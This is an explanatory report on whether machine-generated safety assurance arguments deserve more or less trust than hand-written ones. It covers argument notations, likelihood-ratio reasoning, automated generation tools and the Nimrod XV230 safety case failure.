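# Whether machine-generated assurance arguments deserve more or less trust than hand-written ones

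## What an assurance argument is and what it means to trust one

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning steps and evidence meant to show that a system has some property, usually safety. Engineers call a safety argument and its evidence a safety case, and they write it for a stated system, use and environment. *Safety Cases*, a critical review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before they can be approved, and developers of the most capable AI models have taken up the idea too.

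For most of that history, people wrote the arguments by hand. Software can now assemble one from a machine-readable description of the design, and a large language model can write one on request. Comparing them fairly requires some vocabulary and a definition of trust that applies to all three kinds.

### A small safety case in words

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a rate that a nurse sets, and too high a rate can kill the patient. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) develops part of a safety case for an imaginary infusion pump. A simplified version still has all the important parts.

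An assurance argument has a claim at the top, a statement that is either true or false. For a drug pump, the claim might be that the pump is safe for use on patients. Nobody can test that directly, so the writer breaks it up. The reasoning step is to go through the known hazards and claim that something keeps each one under control. One hazard is that the nurse programs an overdose. To show that this hazard is under control, the writer makes smaller claims, such as that the values entered are the ones the nurse meant to enter, that they match the prescription, and that they suit the patient and the drug. These claims rest on evidence, such as test results for the keypad, training records, and a log of programming errors that the chief nurse reviews every month.

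The argument also includes context and assumptions. Context defines what the claims refer to, such as which pump, hazards and patients (a dose that suits an adult may be far too much for a child). An assumption is a statement the writer relies on without supporting it. Here the writer has to assume that the doctor prescribed the right drug, because a pump cannot detect that the doctor wrote amoxicillin but meant acenocoumarol.

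The reasoning step is the easiest part to skip. Weinstock and Goodenough compare a safety case to a trial, where a jury that sees fingerprints but hears no argument cannot tell what they have to do with the defendant. Their best example is a battery alarm. Suppose the specification calls for an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery dies, and tests show that it sounds on time. The tests may mislead if the engineers ran them only on new batteries, because old ones drain faster. Even flawless tests would leave open whether ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the bed, or whether anyone can hear the alarm over the other machines in the room. The tests support the claim that the alarm meets its specification, but it takes an argument to get from there to the claim that matters, which is that a flat battery will not harm the patient.

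A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, include incomplete evidence and gaps in reasoning. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the manufacturer claims cannot happen. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the support and the claim. For example, if a pump's design document no longer matches the pump that leaves the factory, an argument based on the document no longer supports a claim about the pump, although the pump may still be safe.

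Hawkins's example is an insulin pump whose hazard log, the running list of known hazards, has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows a fourth, allergic reaction to the materials. Every claim about the three listed hazards could be true and the pump could still hurt someone. The writer can easily add the missing hazard to the log and a matching claim to the argument, but the log might still be missing something else, and that doubt never goes away entirely. Hawkins addresses it with evidence about how the team searched for hazards and a scheme for reporting new ones once patients are using the pump. Hawkins also wants the writers to look for defeaters at every level as they write, rather than leave the job to a reviewer at the end, to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already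 believes.

Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, claims are "goals" in rectangles, reasoning steps are "strategies" in parallelograms, and items of evidence are "solutions" in circles. Context and assumptions are attached at the side. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), is named after its three kinds of node. A GSN writer may link a claim directly to the claims beneath it without stating the reasoning. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), whose method builds on CAE, requires an argument node with a written justification between them. Neither notation makes an argument any truer, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) states.

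### Writers, readers and three origins

The developer of a system normally writes its safety case. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reads the cases for infusion pumps. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues report that the agency strongly recommends that manufacturers submit an assurance case when they seek approval to sell a pump. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for advanced AI models, in which the developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it.

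Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to explore every aspect of a safety case. They expect evaluators to understand the main reasons why the system is safe and then examine a few areas of particular interest, without rebuilding the case or checking every detail. This is sensible because safety cases are large and there are few evaluators. Evaluators therefore take much of the case on trust, and how much trust is reasonable depends partly on how the text was produced.

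This report compares three kinds of assurance argument. In a hand-written argument, people compose the claims and the reasoning, even if they draw the diagram with a software tool. In a model-derived argument, fixed rules assemble the text from design models, hazard tables and analysis results. In a language-model-written argument, a large language model composes claims or reasoning. Only the last kind is really new. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers were already discussing automation in detail in 1995.

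Real documents mix all three. Clarissa, the prototype toolset that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, lets engineers build a case by hand and can also fill in parts of it from a library of templates, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. The same team was exploring whether language models such as ChatGPT could reword claims to make them more consistent. Even a small change of wording can turn a claim that the evidence supports into one that it doesn't. So the label "hand-written" or "model-derived" should apply to a single claim or step, and a reviewer would want to know which label applies to each.

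Whether a person or software writes a safety case may also matter for the engineers who would otherwise write it. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work mainly by making engineers understand their own system better, which might not happen if software did the writing. This is still a conjecture, but they suggest that studies of engineers at work could reveal whether it is true. If it is, two pumps could have word-for-word identical safety cases and still not be equally safe.

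### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises. It is sound when, in addition, the premises are true. Take the insulin pump again:

- The hazard log lists every hazard of the pump.
- The design controls every hazard in the log.
- Therefore the design controls every hazard of the pump.

Nobody could fault the logic. But once the allergic reaction turns up, the first premise is false, and the argument is valid and unsound.

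Validity and soundness need different kinds of checking. Validity depends on whether the pieces of the argument fit together, which software checks well. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the drawing tools for their method largely guarantee it. Soundness depends on facts about the pump, the patients and the hospital. Reviewers cannot simply look up whether a premise is true, so Bloomfield and Rushby instead require human evaluators to judge that each step is justified well enough to accept as true.

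Safety engineers disagree about how much logical validity an assurance argument needs. Hawkins, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, holds that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so they add a premise, such as "the team has identified all the hazards", that closes the gap between the evidence and the claim. They argue that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt. Adding the premise doesn't remove the doubt, but makes it explicit, so a reviewer can ask for evidence. That gain seems real but modest, because a generator (the software that produces an argument) can write "all hazards have been identified" as easily as an engineer can, and stating the premise separately doesn't make it more likely to be true.

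### Trust as a ratio of two chances

How much, then, should a convincing argument move someone who reads it? Trust, in the sense used from here on, is the amount by which a convincing argument should raise belief in its claim. Two chances settle it:

trust ratio = (chance of getting such an argument if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of getting it if the claim is false)

The reader multiplies the prior odds on the claim by this ratio, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, to get the new odds. Bloomfield and Rushby list its logarithm among their measures for weighing evidence and trace it to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. They apply it to single items of evidence, such as a set of test results, but it works equally well for a whole argument if the reader treats the argument's arrival as the observation.

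Suppose a regulator is initially 90% confident that a pump is safe, and the manufacturer's process yields a convincing argument for 95% of safe pumps and 50% of unsafe ones. Among a thousand such pumps, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 50 of the 100 unsafe ones would get a convincing argument. Of those 905 pumps, 855 are safe, so a convincing argument should raise the regulator's confidence to about 94.5%. Equivalently, a convincing argument is 1.9 times as likely for a safe pump as for an unsafe one (0.95 ÷ 0.50), which raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to 17.1:1.

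If a more fluent process produces a convincing argument for 99% of safe pumps and 99% of unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds that a pump is safe stay at 9 to 1, and the regulator is still 90% confident after reading the argument, however well written it is.

Nearly all the possible improvement in the first process would come from producing convincing arguments for unsafe pumps less often. Cutting that rate from 50% to 5% would raise the regulator's belief that a pump is safe from 94.5% to 99.4%, while raising the rate for safe pumps from 95% to 100% would raise it only to 94.7%. If the first process fails to produce a convincing argument, the regulator's confidence should drop to about 47%, whereas a failure of the fluent process should not change it at all.

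These figures are invented. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. That evidence consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of individual projects, rather than measured rates for safe and unsafe systems. Both chances also depend on the reader, since an argument that convinces a hurried official may not convince an expert with a month to review it.

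Under this definition, ease of production matters as well as the quality of the text. Suppose the manufacturer runs the first process four times per pump and submits an argument if any attempt is convincing. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe pump gets through about 94% of the time and a safe one almost always. The regulator's belief after reading a convincing argument falls from 94.5% to about 90.6%, even though the individual arguments are no worse. An engineering team that needs months for each attempt will rarely make four, but with a language model four attempts might take an afternoon.

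Something like this has happened in other kinds of writing. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied proposals on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short digital jobs where an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes. According to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, a proposal tailored to the job used to predict that the worker would complete it successfully. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals at one click. After AI writing arrived, tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers hired, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. The loss was only partial in experiments that Columbia Business School reports, where generative AI cut evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%.

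*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints, using publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough stand-in for quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without a language model, but a worse chance in papers written with one. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause, and they detected AI use imperfectly and from abstracts alone. The papers also date from before mid-2024, when the models were much weaker.

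None of this transfers directly to safety cases. A job proposal is nearly all prose, while a safety case points to test results and analyses that a reviewer can ask to see and that still cost money to produce. Effort alone is also no reason to trust an argument. A team can spend a year building a persuasive argument for a dangerous pump, and accident investigators have found hand-written cases that were close to worthless. An argument deserves trust only to the extent that it would be harder to produce if the system were unsafe. A generator that takes little effort to run can meet this condition if it stops when support is missing. The templates in Clarissa, for instance, can carry preconditions that someone must satisfy before the tool may apply them. A generator that always finishes the document, whether or not the pump is safe, has a ratio close to 1 unless a reviewer rejects the arguments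 that lack support.

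## Demonstrations of arguments built from design models and analyses

For more than a decade, researchers have been building tools that generate assurance arguments and can stop when support is missing. In most of these tools, people write the reasoning once, as a template, and fixed rules fill in the details of a particular system from its design models, hazard tables and test results. The demonstrations show that this process works mechanically, but they offer much less evidence about whether the resulting arguments deserve more trust than hand-written ones.

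### Filling the blanks in a pattern

Engineers call these templates argument patterns. A pattern might contain a claim about "{Function}", where the braces mark a blank that an engineer working on a car would replace with the name of a function such as braking. Engineers usually fill in the blanks by hand, using design documents or asking colleagues. In 2015 Hawkins, Habli and colleagues showed in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* how a program could do it.

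The test system is a controller that encrypts messages. It receives plain text from a "red" network and sends encrypted text to a "black" one. The black network has to read the address on each message, so the header skips encryption and goes through a component called the bypass, while the content goes through a component called crypto. The security policy is that no unencrypted content may reach the black network. Only crypto and the bypass need to be trustworthy, however badly the rest of the software behaves.

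The pattern's top claim is that the system enforces its policy. Beneath it are a claim that each trusted component enforces its own local policy, made separately for each component, and a claim that the components together guarantee the system's policy. The blanks to fill in include the system's name and the number and names of the trusted components.

A description of the controller in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a machine-readable notation for a system's parts and connections, supplies the missing details. Between the pattern and the description sits a "weaving model", which records what kind of AADL element belongs in each blank. The program then works as follows:

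1. It goes through the pattern node by node and copies any node without blanks straight into the output.
2. For a node with a blank, it looks up the right kind of element in the weaving model, finds the elements of that kind in the design, and writes their names into the node.
3. Where the pattern calls for one claim per component, it counts the components and makes that many copies of the claim, along with everything beneath it.
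4. Where no machine-readable model exists for a blank, it leaves the blank for an engineer to fill.

Most arguments need several models. A claim about how a component fails might draw on the design, a model of its possible errors, a table of failures and their effects, and a description of how the engineers produced that table. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly explain in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation* that a full argument must also cover how carefully the design was analysed, which a design description doesn't include. The weaving model therefore also records how the models relate to one another, which engineers often leave unwritten.

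The same paper lists eliminating human error in filling patterns as a benefit. But people still write the pattern, which Hawkins and colleagues regard as creative work that will largely stay manual, and they still specify what goes in each blank. A mistake in either would reappear in every argument that depends on it. Still, a reviewer can check one mapping far more carefully than a hundred hand-filled claims, so automatic filling is probably an improvement.

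But the encryption controller also shows a limit of the method. Suppose the untrusted red software hides a secret in a valid header, for instance in its choice of addresses. Crypto would still encrypt everything it sends out and the bypass would still pass only valid headers, but the secret would reach the black network. The generator would produce the same argument, including the now-false claim that the components together guarantee the policy.

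### AdvoCATE and the Swift aircraft

In *AdvoCATE*, Denney, Pai and Pohl started from the evidence instead. AdvoCATE is a toolset from NASA's Ames Research Center, demonstrated in 2012 on Swift, an unmanned aircraft being developed there. Engineers drew the upper part of the argument by hand, from the claim that Swift is safe down through its subsystems and hazards. The lower part came from AUTOCERT, a program that tries to prove mathematically that software meets formal requirements.

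AdvoCATE converted the record of each proof into a piece of argument. Required properties of the program's variables became claims, the conditions to be proved became smaller claims, and the proofs became evidence. Some of the flight software relied on external library functions, and claims about those could be supported by testing or inspection. AdvoCATE then attached these pieces to hand-drawn claims with matching tags.

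The result had 533 nodes: 220 claims, 107 strategies, 133 items of context, 65 items of evidence, five assumptions and three justifications. AdvoCATE counted 157 of the claims as developed, a coverage of 0.71, and put the other 63 on a to-do list. The list included the claims that the design of the flight management system is correct and that failure hazards in the cruise phase are under control.

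That is an advantage over a generator that always finishes the document, because anyone can see the gaps. The coverage figure is less useful because it depends on whether a claim still carries a "to be developed" mark, so poor evidence counts as much as good evidence. Denney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures concern structure and syntax, and that metrics alone are not necessarily an assessment. Five assumptions also seems very few for an argument of this size about an aircraft, and the count doesn't show whether the argument depends on only five or its writers noticed only five.

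The 2012 version did not fill in patterns. *Checkable Safety Cases*, by Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, describes how later versions do this with a table that matches each blank to the identifier of a particular hazard, requirement or part of the design.

### After a design change

Yan, Foster and Habli (2021) point out in *Safety Case Generation by Model-based Engineering* that people build AdvoCATE's table by hand and must update it whenever a hazard or requirement is added or removed. A weaving model instead links blanks to kinds of element, so if the encryption controller gained a third trusted component, the next run would add a claim about it without any change to the weaving model.

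Weaving works only on information in a formal modelling language. Hazard analyses are mostly kept in spreadsheets, so an argument woven from design models alone tends to lack its upper part, which covers the hazards. *ACCESS* (2024) also criticises generation with weaving models for putting design information into the argument without providing a way to trace the argument back to the engineering documents.

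Someone also has to notice when an argument needs regenerating. Cârlan and colleagues address this with consistency checks that run when an engineering model changes, and they demonstrate the checks on a system that drives a car through city intersections. The tool warns engineers when a claim refers to a deleted requirement or when no claim covers a new one. When the researchers changed "medium range zone" to "long range zone" in a requirement for the car's sensors, the old verification result went out of date. Other checks confirm that requirements trace to the right safety goal and have the right level of stringency.

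One of these checks, "argument completeness", is much weaker than it sounds. It requires only that every item on the hazard or requirement list have a claim.

### Three hazards, then two

Suppose the maker of a drug pump has this hazard table:

| Hazard | Safety requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the nurse programs an overdose | The pump refuses any rate above the drug's limit | Keypad test, passed |
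| H2: the battery dies without warning | An alarm sounds at least ten minutes before the battery dies | Battery test, passed |
| H3: air enters the patient's vein | The pump stops when its sensor detects a bubble | Bubble test, passed |

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Generation of Hazard-Driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases*, have an algorithm that turns such a table into an argument row by row. It creates a claim for each hazard, then claims for its causes, for the safety requirements and for the checks on them, and finally links in the evidence. Without the separate claims for causes and checks, the GSN fragment for the pump would look like this:

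- **Goal:** The pump is safe for use on patients.
  - **Context:** The hazard table.
  - **Strategy:** Argue over every hazard in the table.
    - **Goal:** H1, an overdose, is under control.
      - **Goal:** The pump refuses any rate above the drug's limit.
        - **Solution:** Keypad test, passed.
    - **Goal:** H2, a dead battery, is under control.
      - **Goal:** An alarm sounds at least ten minutes before the battery dies.
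        - **Solution:** Battery test, passed.
    - **Goal:** H3, air in the vein, is under control.
      - **Goal:** The pump stops when its sensor detects a bubble.
        - **Solution:** Bubble test, passed.

The fragment has twelve nodes and seven claims. Every hazard in the table has a claim, every claim about a hazard refers to an existing row, and AdvoCATE's coverage measure would be 7 out of 7.

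Suppose someone now deletes H3. A tool like the one from Cârlan and colleagues would warn that the claim about air refers to a missing row, and the engineer would regenerate the argument. The new version has nine nodes and five claims. Every hazard in the table has a claim, every claim about a hazard refers to an existing row, and coverage is 5 out of 5. The top claim is worded exactly as before, but the pump can still kill a patient with an air bubble if the sensor fails.

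Deleting the row may also improve the figures. If nobody had run the bubble test, six of the seven claims would count as developed, a coverage of 0.86. The manufacturer could raise that to 1.00 by paying for the test, or by deleting the row at no cost.

Something similar happens in the intersection demonstration. The engineers deleted a requirement that the car detect potholes and small objects that could affect how it moves, because detecting them hindered the system's performance. The tool correctly reported the broken link, but an engineer can clear that warning by either restoring the requirement or removing the claim. There may have been a good reason to drop the requirement, but the consistency checks don't require anyone to record it, and a reviewer would want to know it.

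Catching a deleted row takes information from outside the current table, such as its revision history or the hazard list for an earlier pump.

### Generating assertions and assumptions

Later tools also produce some of the evidence. Yan and colleagues applied their method to an autonomous underwater vehicle with a safety component that switches between operator control and three automatic modes for different levels of collision risk. The operator must be able to take over from any automatic mode. The generator searched the design model, wrote a claim for each automatic mode, and found the transition to operator control that supports each claim. If a designer added another automatic mode, the next run would require a transition from that one as well.

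The generator also wrote a formal assertion that the vehicle can reach operator control, in a form that FDR, a model checker, can test by searching through the states the model can get into. Engineers normally write such assertions by hand, and few have the training. However, people must fill in the hazard table in fixed phrases that the generator can parse, and in 2022 someone still had to run FDR manually. The assertion could also hold for a vehicle whose radio link fails when the operator needs it, unless somebody included the link in the model.

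Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, deal with omissions more openly. Their example system warns pilots about possible collisions. The hazard analysis works down from losses, such as the loss of the aircraft, to commands or advice that could be unsafe and the scenarios that could lead to them. At each level, the generated argument includes an explicit assumption, for instance that the team has identified every relevant loss. It also includes a task that would justify the assumption, such as a peer review. The software tracks whether people have judged each task adequate and carried it out. In the demonstration, they had justified 12 assumptions and completed 8 of the tasks.

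To demonstrate their checks, Ahlbrecht and colleagues emptied one node's list of unsafe advice, and the software raised a warning. An empty list is easy to detect, but an incomplete one is not. The analysis had found three ways in which advice to the pilot could be unsafe, and the check would still pass if there were a fourth. The researchers rely on human review to find such omissions, and they warn that automation may create false confidence. Attaching this doubt to the argument at least makes someone responsible for looking for what the analysis missed.

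The top-level claim can also be wrong. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that breaks a formal claim into smaller ones and searches a store of evidence for support. Developers decide what evidence is sufficient. In the paper's example, a model car must brake in time to keep a minimum distance from the car in front, and a human expert translated this requirement into a formula. The printed formula has the inequality backwards, so it requires the measured distance to be no greater than the minimum. The error may be only in the paper, but if it had also been in the tool, the rules would have broken down the wrong requirement just as readily as the right one.

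### Building arguments from reusable theories

Clarissa, the toolset that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, reuses larger pieces of argument, which Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues call theories in *CLARISSA*. Each theory is ready-made and comes with its own justification, so experts can examine it once and engineers can apply it many times, much as programmers call a function.

One theory concerns a demanding way of testing aircraft software, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The theory covers how to do the testing, what evidence it must produce, what could go wrong and which claims it can support. An engineer who uses the theory to argue that the code contains no unintended functions must also justify applying it to that code. The team's example is ArduCopter, open-source drone software, on surveillance flights within a fixed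 area. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which reuses the example, describes the case as realistically sized.

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a research prototype called the Synthesis Assistant. An engineer supplies the top claim, the structure of the system, the available evidence, possible defeaters and a set of theories, and the program assembles the argument. It can also generate every argument that satisfies a constraint and select one by cost or by how hard it is to follow. Bloomfield wants reviewers to spend their effort on whether the theories are right and apply to the case, and calls the rest "knitting".

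This seems the most promising of the approaches here, because a small library of theories could receive far more scrutiny than any single safety case does. But if one theory in the library is too permissive, a program that searches for the argument that is easiest to support will tend to find it. This resembles a manufacturer's four attempts at a convincing argument, except that a program can try thousands.

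Synthesis also requires claims in a logical language, and most real claims are in English. In a trial, Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases. It preserved the meaning of 249 and altered or lost part of the meaning of the other 36, or 13%. From one claim it dropped the words "necessary to support safe operations". Current models would probably do better. But the trial checked the results by translating them back into English and comparing, and this method can miss errors even with better models. If a claim that someone performed a threat assessment turns into a claim that the assessment is adequate, a faithful translation back into English will also include "adequate", and anyone comparing only the two translations will find that they match.

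### What ARCOS delivered

Clarissa was part of Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS), a larger programme under DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* justifies the programme on the grounds that evaluators face so much evidence that their reviews can become superficial, incomplete or unacceptably slow, and that different evaluators interpret vague requirements differently. ARCOS set out to automate the evaluation of evidence as well as the construction of arguments. Including evaluation is right if the aim is trust, since better evaluation could stop more arguments for unsafe systems from being accepted.

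The programme delivered tools for several stages of assurance. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes how to produce evidence while engineers design new software, from its requirements down to its code. The evidence goes into RACK, a system from GE Aerospace and Galois. RACK gathers records from requirements tools, code repositories and other sources into one searchable collection, according to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. Clarissa supports building and assessing the argument itself. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces a public site for the programme's tools, data and lessons learned.

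The evidence about performance is thinner. In June 2024, C4ISRNet's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* reported an official's view that automatic verification was viable and that ARCOS was still working on it. Lockheed Martin began introducing a tool called ArcCert under DARPA's auspices and has since tried it in pilot projects. Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* reports that ArcCert took in engineering records largely automatically and built arguments against civil and military aviation standards. Users said that preparing for certification took less time and effort, but Traub gives no figures. DARPA's page lists aims and techniques but no results. The best evidence about trust would come from giving the tools arguments with planted flaws and counting how many flaws they catch, but none of these accounts includes such an experiment.

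### What the demonstrations measured

| Demonstration | System | Reported size or result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Encryption controller | One complete high-level argument; feasibility only |
| Denney and colleagues | Swift unmanned aircraft | 533 nodes; 71% of claims developed |
| Cârlan and colleagues | Car at city intersections | Five kinds of automated check, with example warnings |
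| Yan and colleagues | Underwater vehicle | One hazard; three claims from a search of the design model |
| Ahlbrecht and colleagues | Aircraft collision warning | 12 justified assumptions and 8 completed tasks in a simplified example |
| Traub | Lockheed Martin pilot projects | Users report savings of time and effort; no figures |

It would be unfair to judge these engineering demonstrations as controlled trials, but none of them reports a running time, a count of errors found in a real safety case, or a comparison with a hand-written argument for the same system. *Computer-Aided Generation of Assurance Cases* likewise presents its aerospace case studies as illustrations of effectiveness, efficiency and scalability.

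Because these tools build arguments from a design model, a generator without bugs (a regulator may want evidence of that) produces claims about components that can be traced to specific places in the model and agree with it. The claims stay current as long as someone reruns the generator. Hawkins and colleagues complain of "cartoon arguments", hand-written cases that follow a familiar outline but contain too little about the actual system. Such arguments are harder to produce with a generator that has to take the details from the design.

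In *Resolute*, Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) present a tool that generates arguments from AADL models and explicit logical rules, and they argue that the results are more rigorous than traditional assurance arguments. This is plausible for validity, but the rules can't establish soundness because they can't show that the model is true of the world, that the hazard table is complete or that the pattern's reasoning is good. Evidence computed from the same model won't reveal the model's errors either.

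A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Imagine a perfect generator, which produces a convincing argument for every safe system and refuses one to every unsafe system whose flaw appears in the models. It will still produce one for an unsafe system whose flaw is missing from the models. So:

highest possible trust ratio = 1 ÷ (share of unsafe systems whose flaws are missing from the models)

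If half of unsafe systems have flaws of that kind, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and a regulator who starts out 90% confident should end up at most about 94.7% confident. If a tenth do, the limit is 10 and the regulator can reach about 98.9%. The case for trusting model-derived arguments depends heavily on the share of unsafe systems with such flaws, which none of the demonstrations in the table estimates.

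### Why a proof checker earns more trust

One machine-written argument that deserves almost complete trust is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in a language called Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

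Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, which would be impossible in a day, because Lean has a small core program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. People need to trust that program and the axioms, and to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. After that, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed. Failed attempts would weaken trust in a safety case, but a checker that almost never accepts a proof of a false statement has an enormous trust ratio however often someone tries.

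Engineers could pair a generator of assurance arguments with a small, separate checker that confirms that each claim matches the design model and each step follows the rules. For those checks, it would no longer matter whether a person, a set of rules or a language model had written the argument. The premises would still need separate justification. Nobody can define "safe for use on patients" as exactly as mathematicians can define the Riemann hypothesis, and no proof can show that a hazard table is complete.

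The Swift argument contains both kinds of material. With a trustworthy checker, it wouldn't matter who wrote the proofs about the flight software. But AdvoCATE's to-do list includes the unfinished claim that a variable called srcWpPos holds a position in north-east coordinates. A proof can use that claim as a premise, and the checker will accept the proof even if the aircraft's other systems supply the position in another form.

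## What accident inquiries found in hand-written safety cases

Machine-generated arguments have to be at least as good as hand-written ones, which are sometimes poor. The most detailed accounts of poor hand-written arguments come from accident inquiries, whose investigators read the working documents and interview the people involved. Each failure they found is one that a generator might have prevented, reproduced in a tidier form or made more likely.

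### The fire on Nimrod XV230

The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the independent inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

In the executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave has no doubt that the fire started when fuel got into a compartment and reached a hot-air duct running through it. The source of the fuel is less certain because most of the wreckage disappeared. It was most likely an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and next most likely a leaking coupling. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) puts the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach that part of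 the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

Manufacturers had created this hazard in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s were warnings, as was the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. By then people had been working on a safety case for the Nimrod for more than three years.

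### How hazard H73 became tolerable

According to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, that work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in a PowerPoint session in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, had both labels. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state.

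The project team then had to deal with the remaining hazards, and it classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that it plainly was not. Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, gave evidence that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable". Baber said a higher grade would have led to further action.

QinetiQ, nominally the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, could have caught these mistakes. But it sent someone who had not been adequately briefed to the critical meeting, and it signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. It never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so nobody independent read it.

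Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case a formality to those who held it. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. For roughly the first twenty years the aircraft had no permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, so those years provided little evidence about the overflow that probably fed the fire. The RAF also used its Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s, when they were already old.

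The project team was under pressure as well. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a logistics organisation that had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A team that examined the fleet in 1998 warned about low staffing and overstretch. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting about its report.

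Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The second claim is harder to establish, since nobody can rerun those four years with more careful engineers, but it is plausible because the hazard was already on the list, with a number.

### A generator's treatment of H73

Suppose a rule-based generator had built the argument from the Nimrod hazard table. Its treatment of H73 would have depended entirely on the entry:

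| Stage | Entry for H73 | Generated argument |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems' handover, 2004 | Open, unclassified | The claim about H73 lacks support and goes on a to-do list |
| After the project team's classification | Tolerable | The claim about H73 counts as developed |

Nothing about the aircraft changed between the two rows.

A generator could have helped at the handover. Because 40% of the hazards were still open, it would have counted at most 60% of the hazard claims as developed. If that figure were on the first page, it would be hard to miss, even for someone who read no further. But BAE Systems already knew how much was unfinished. The customer would have benefited only if it had run the generator itself or received the output unedited.

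Once the hazard had been misclassified, the generator would have reproduced the error. If someone wrongly grades an explosion as improbable, rules that combine likelihood with severity will give the wrong risk rating every time. A stricter pattern could require an analysis behind every "tolerable" rating, which would at least have forced someone to attach a document, though the analysis in it might still have been poor.

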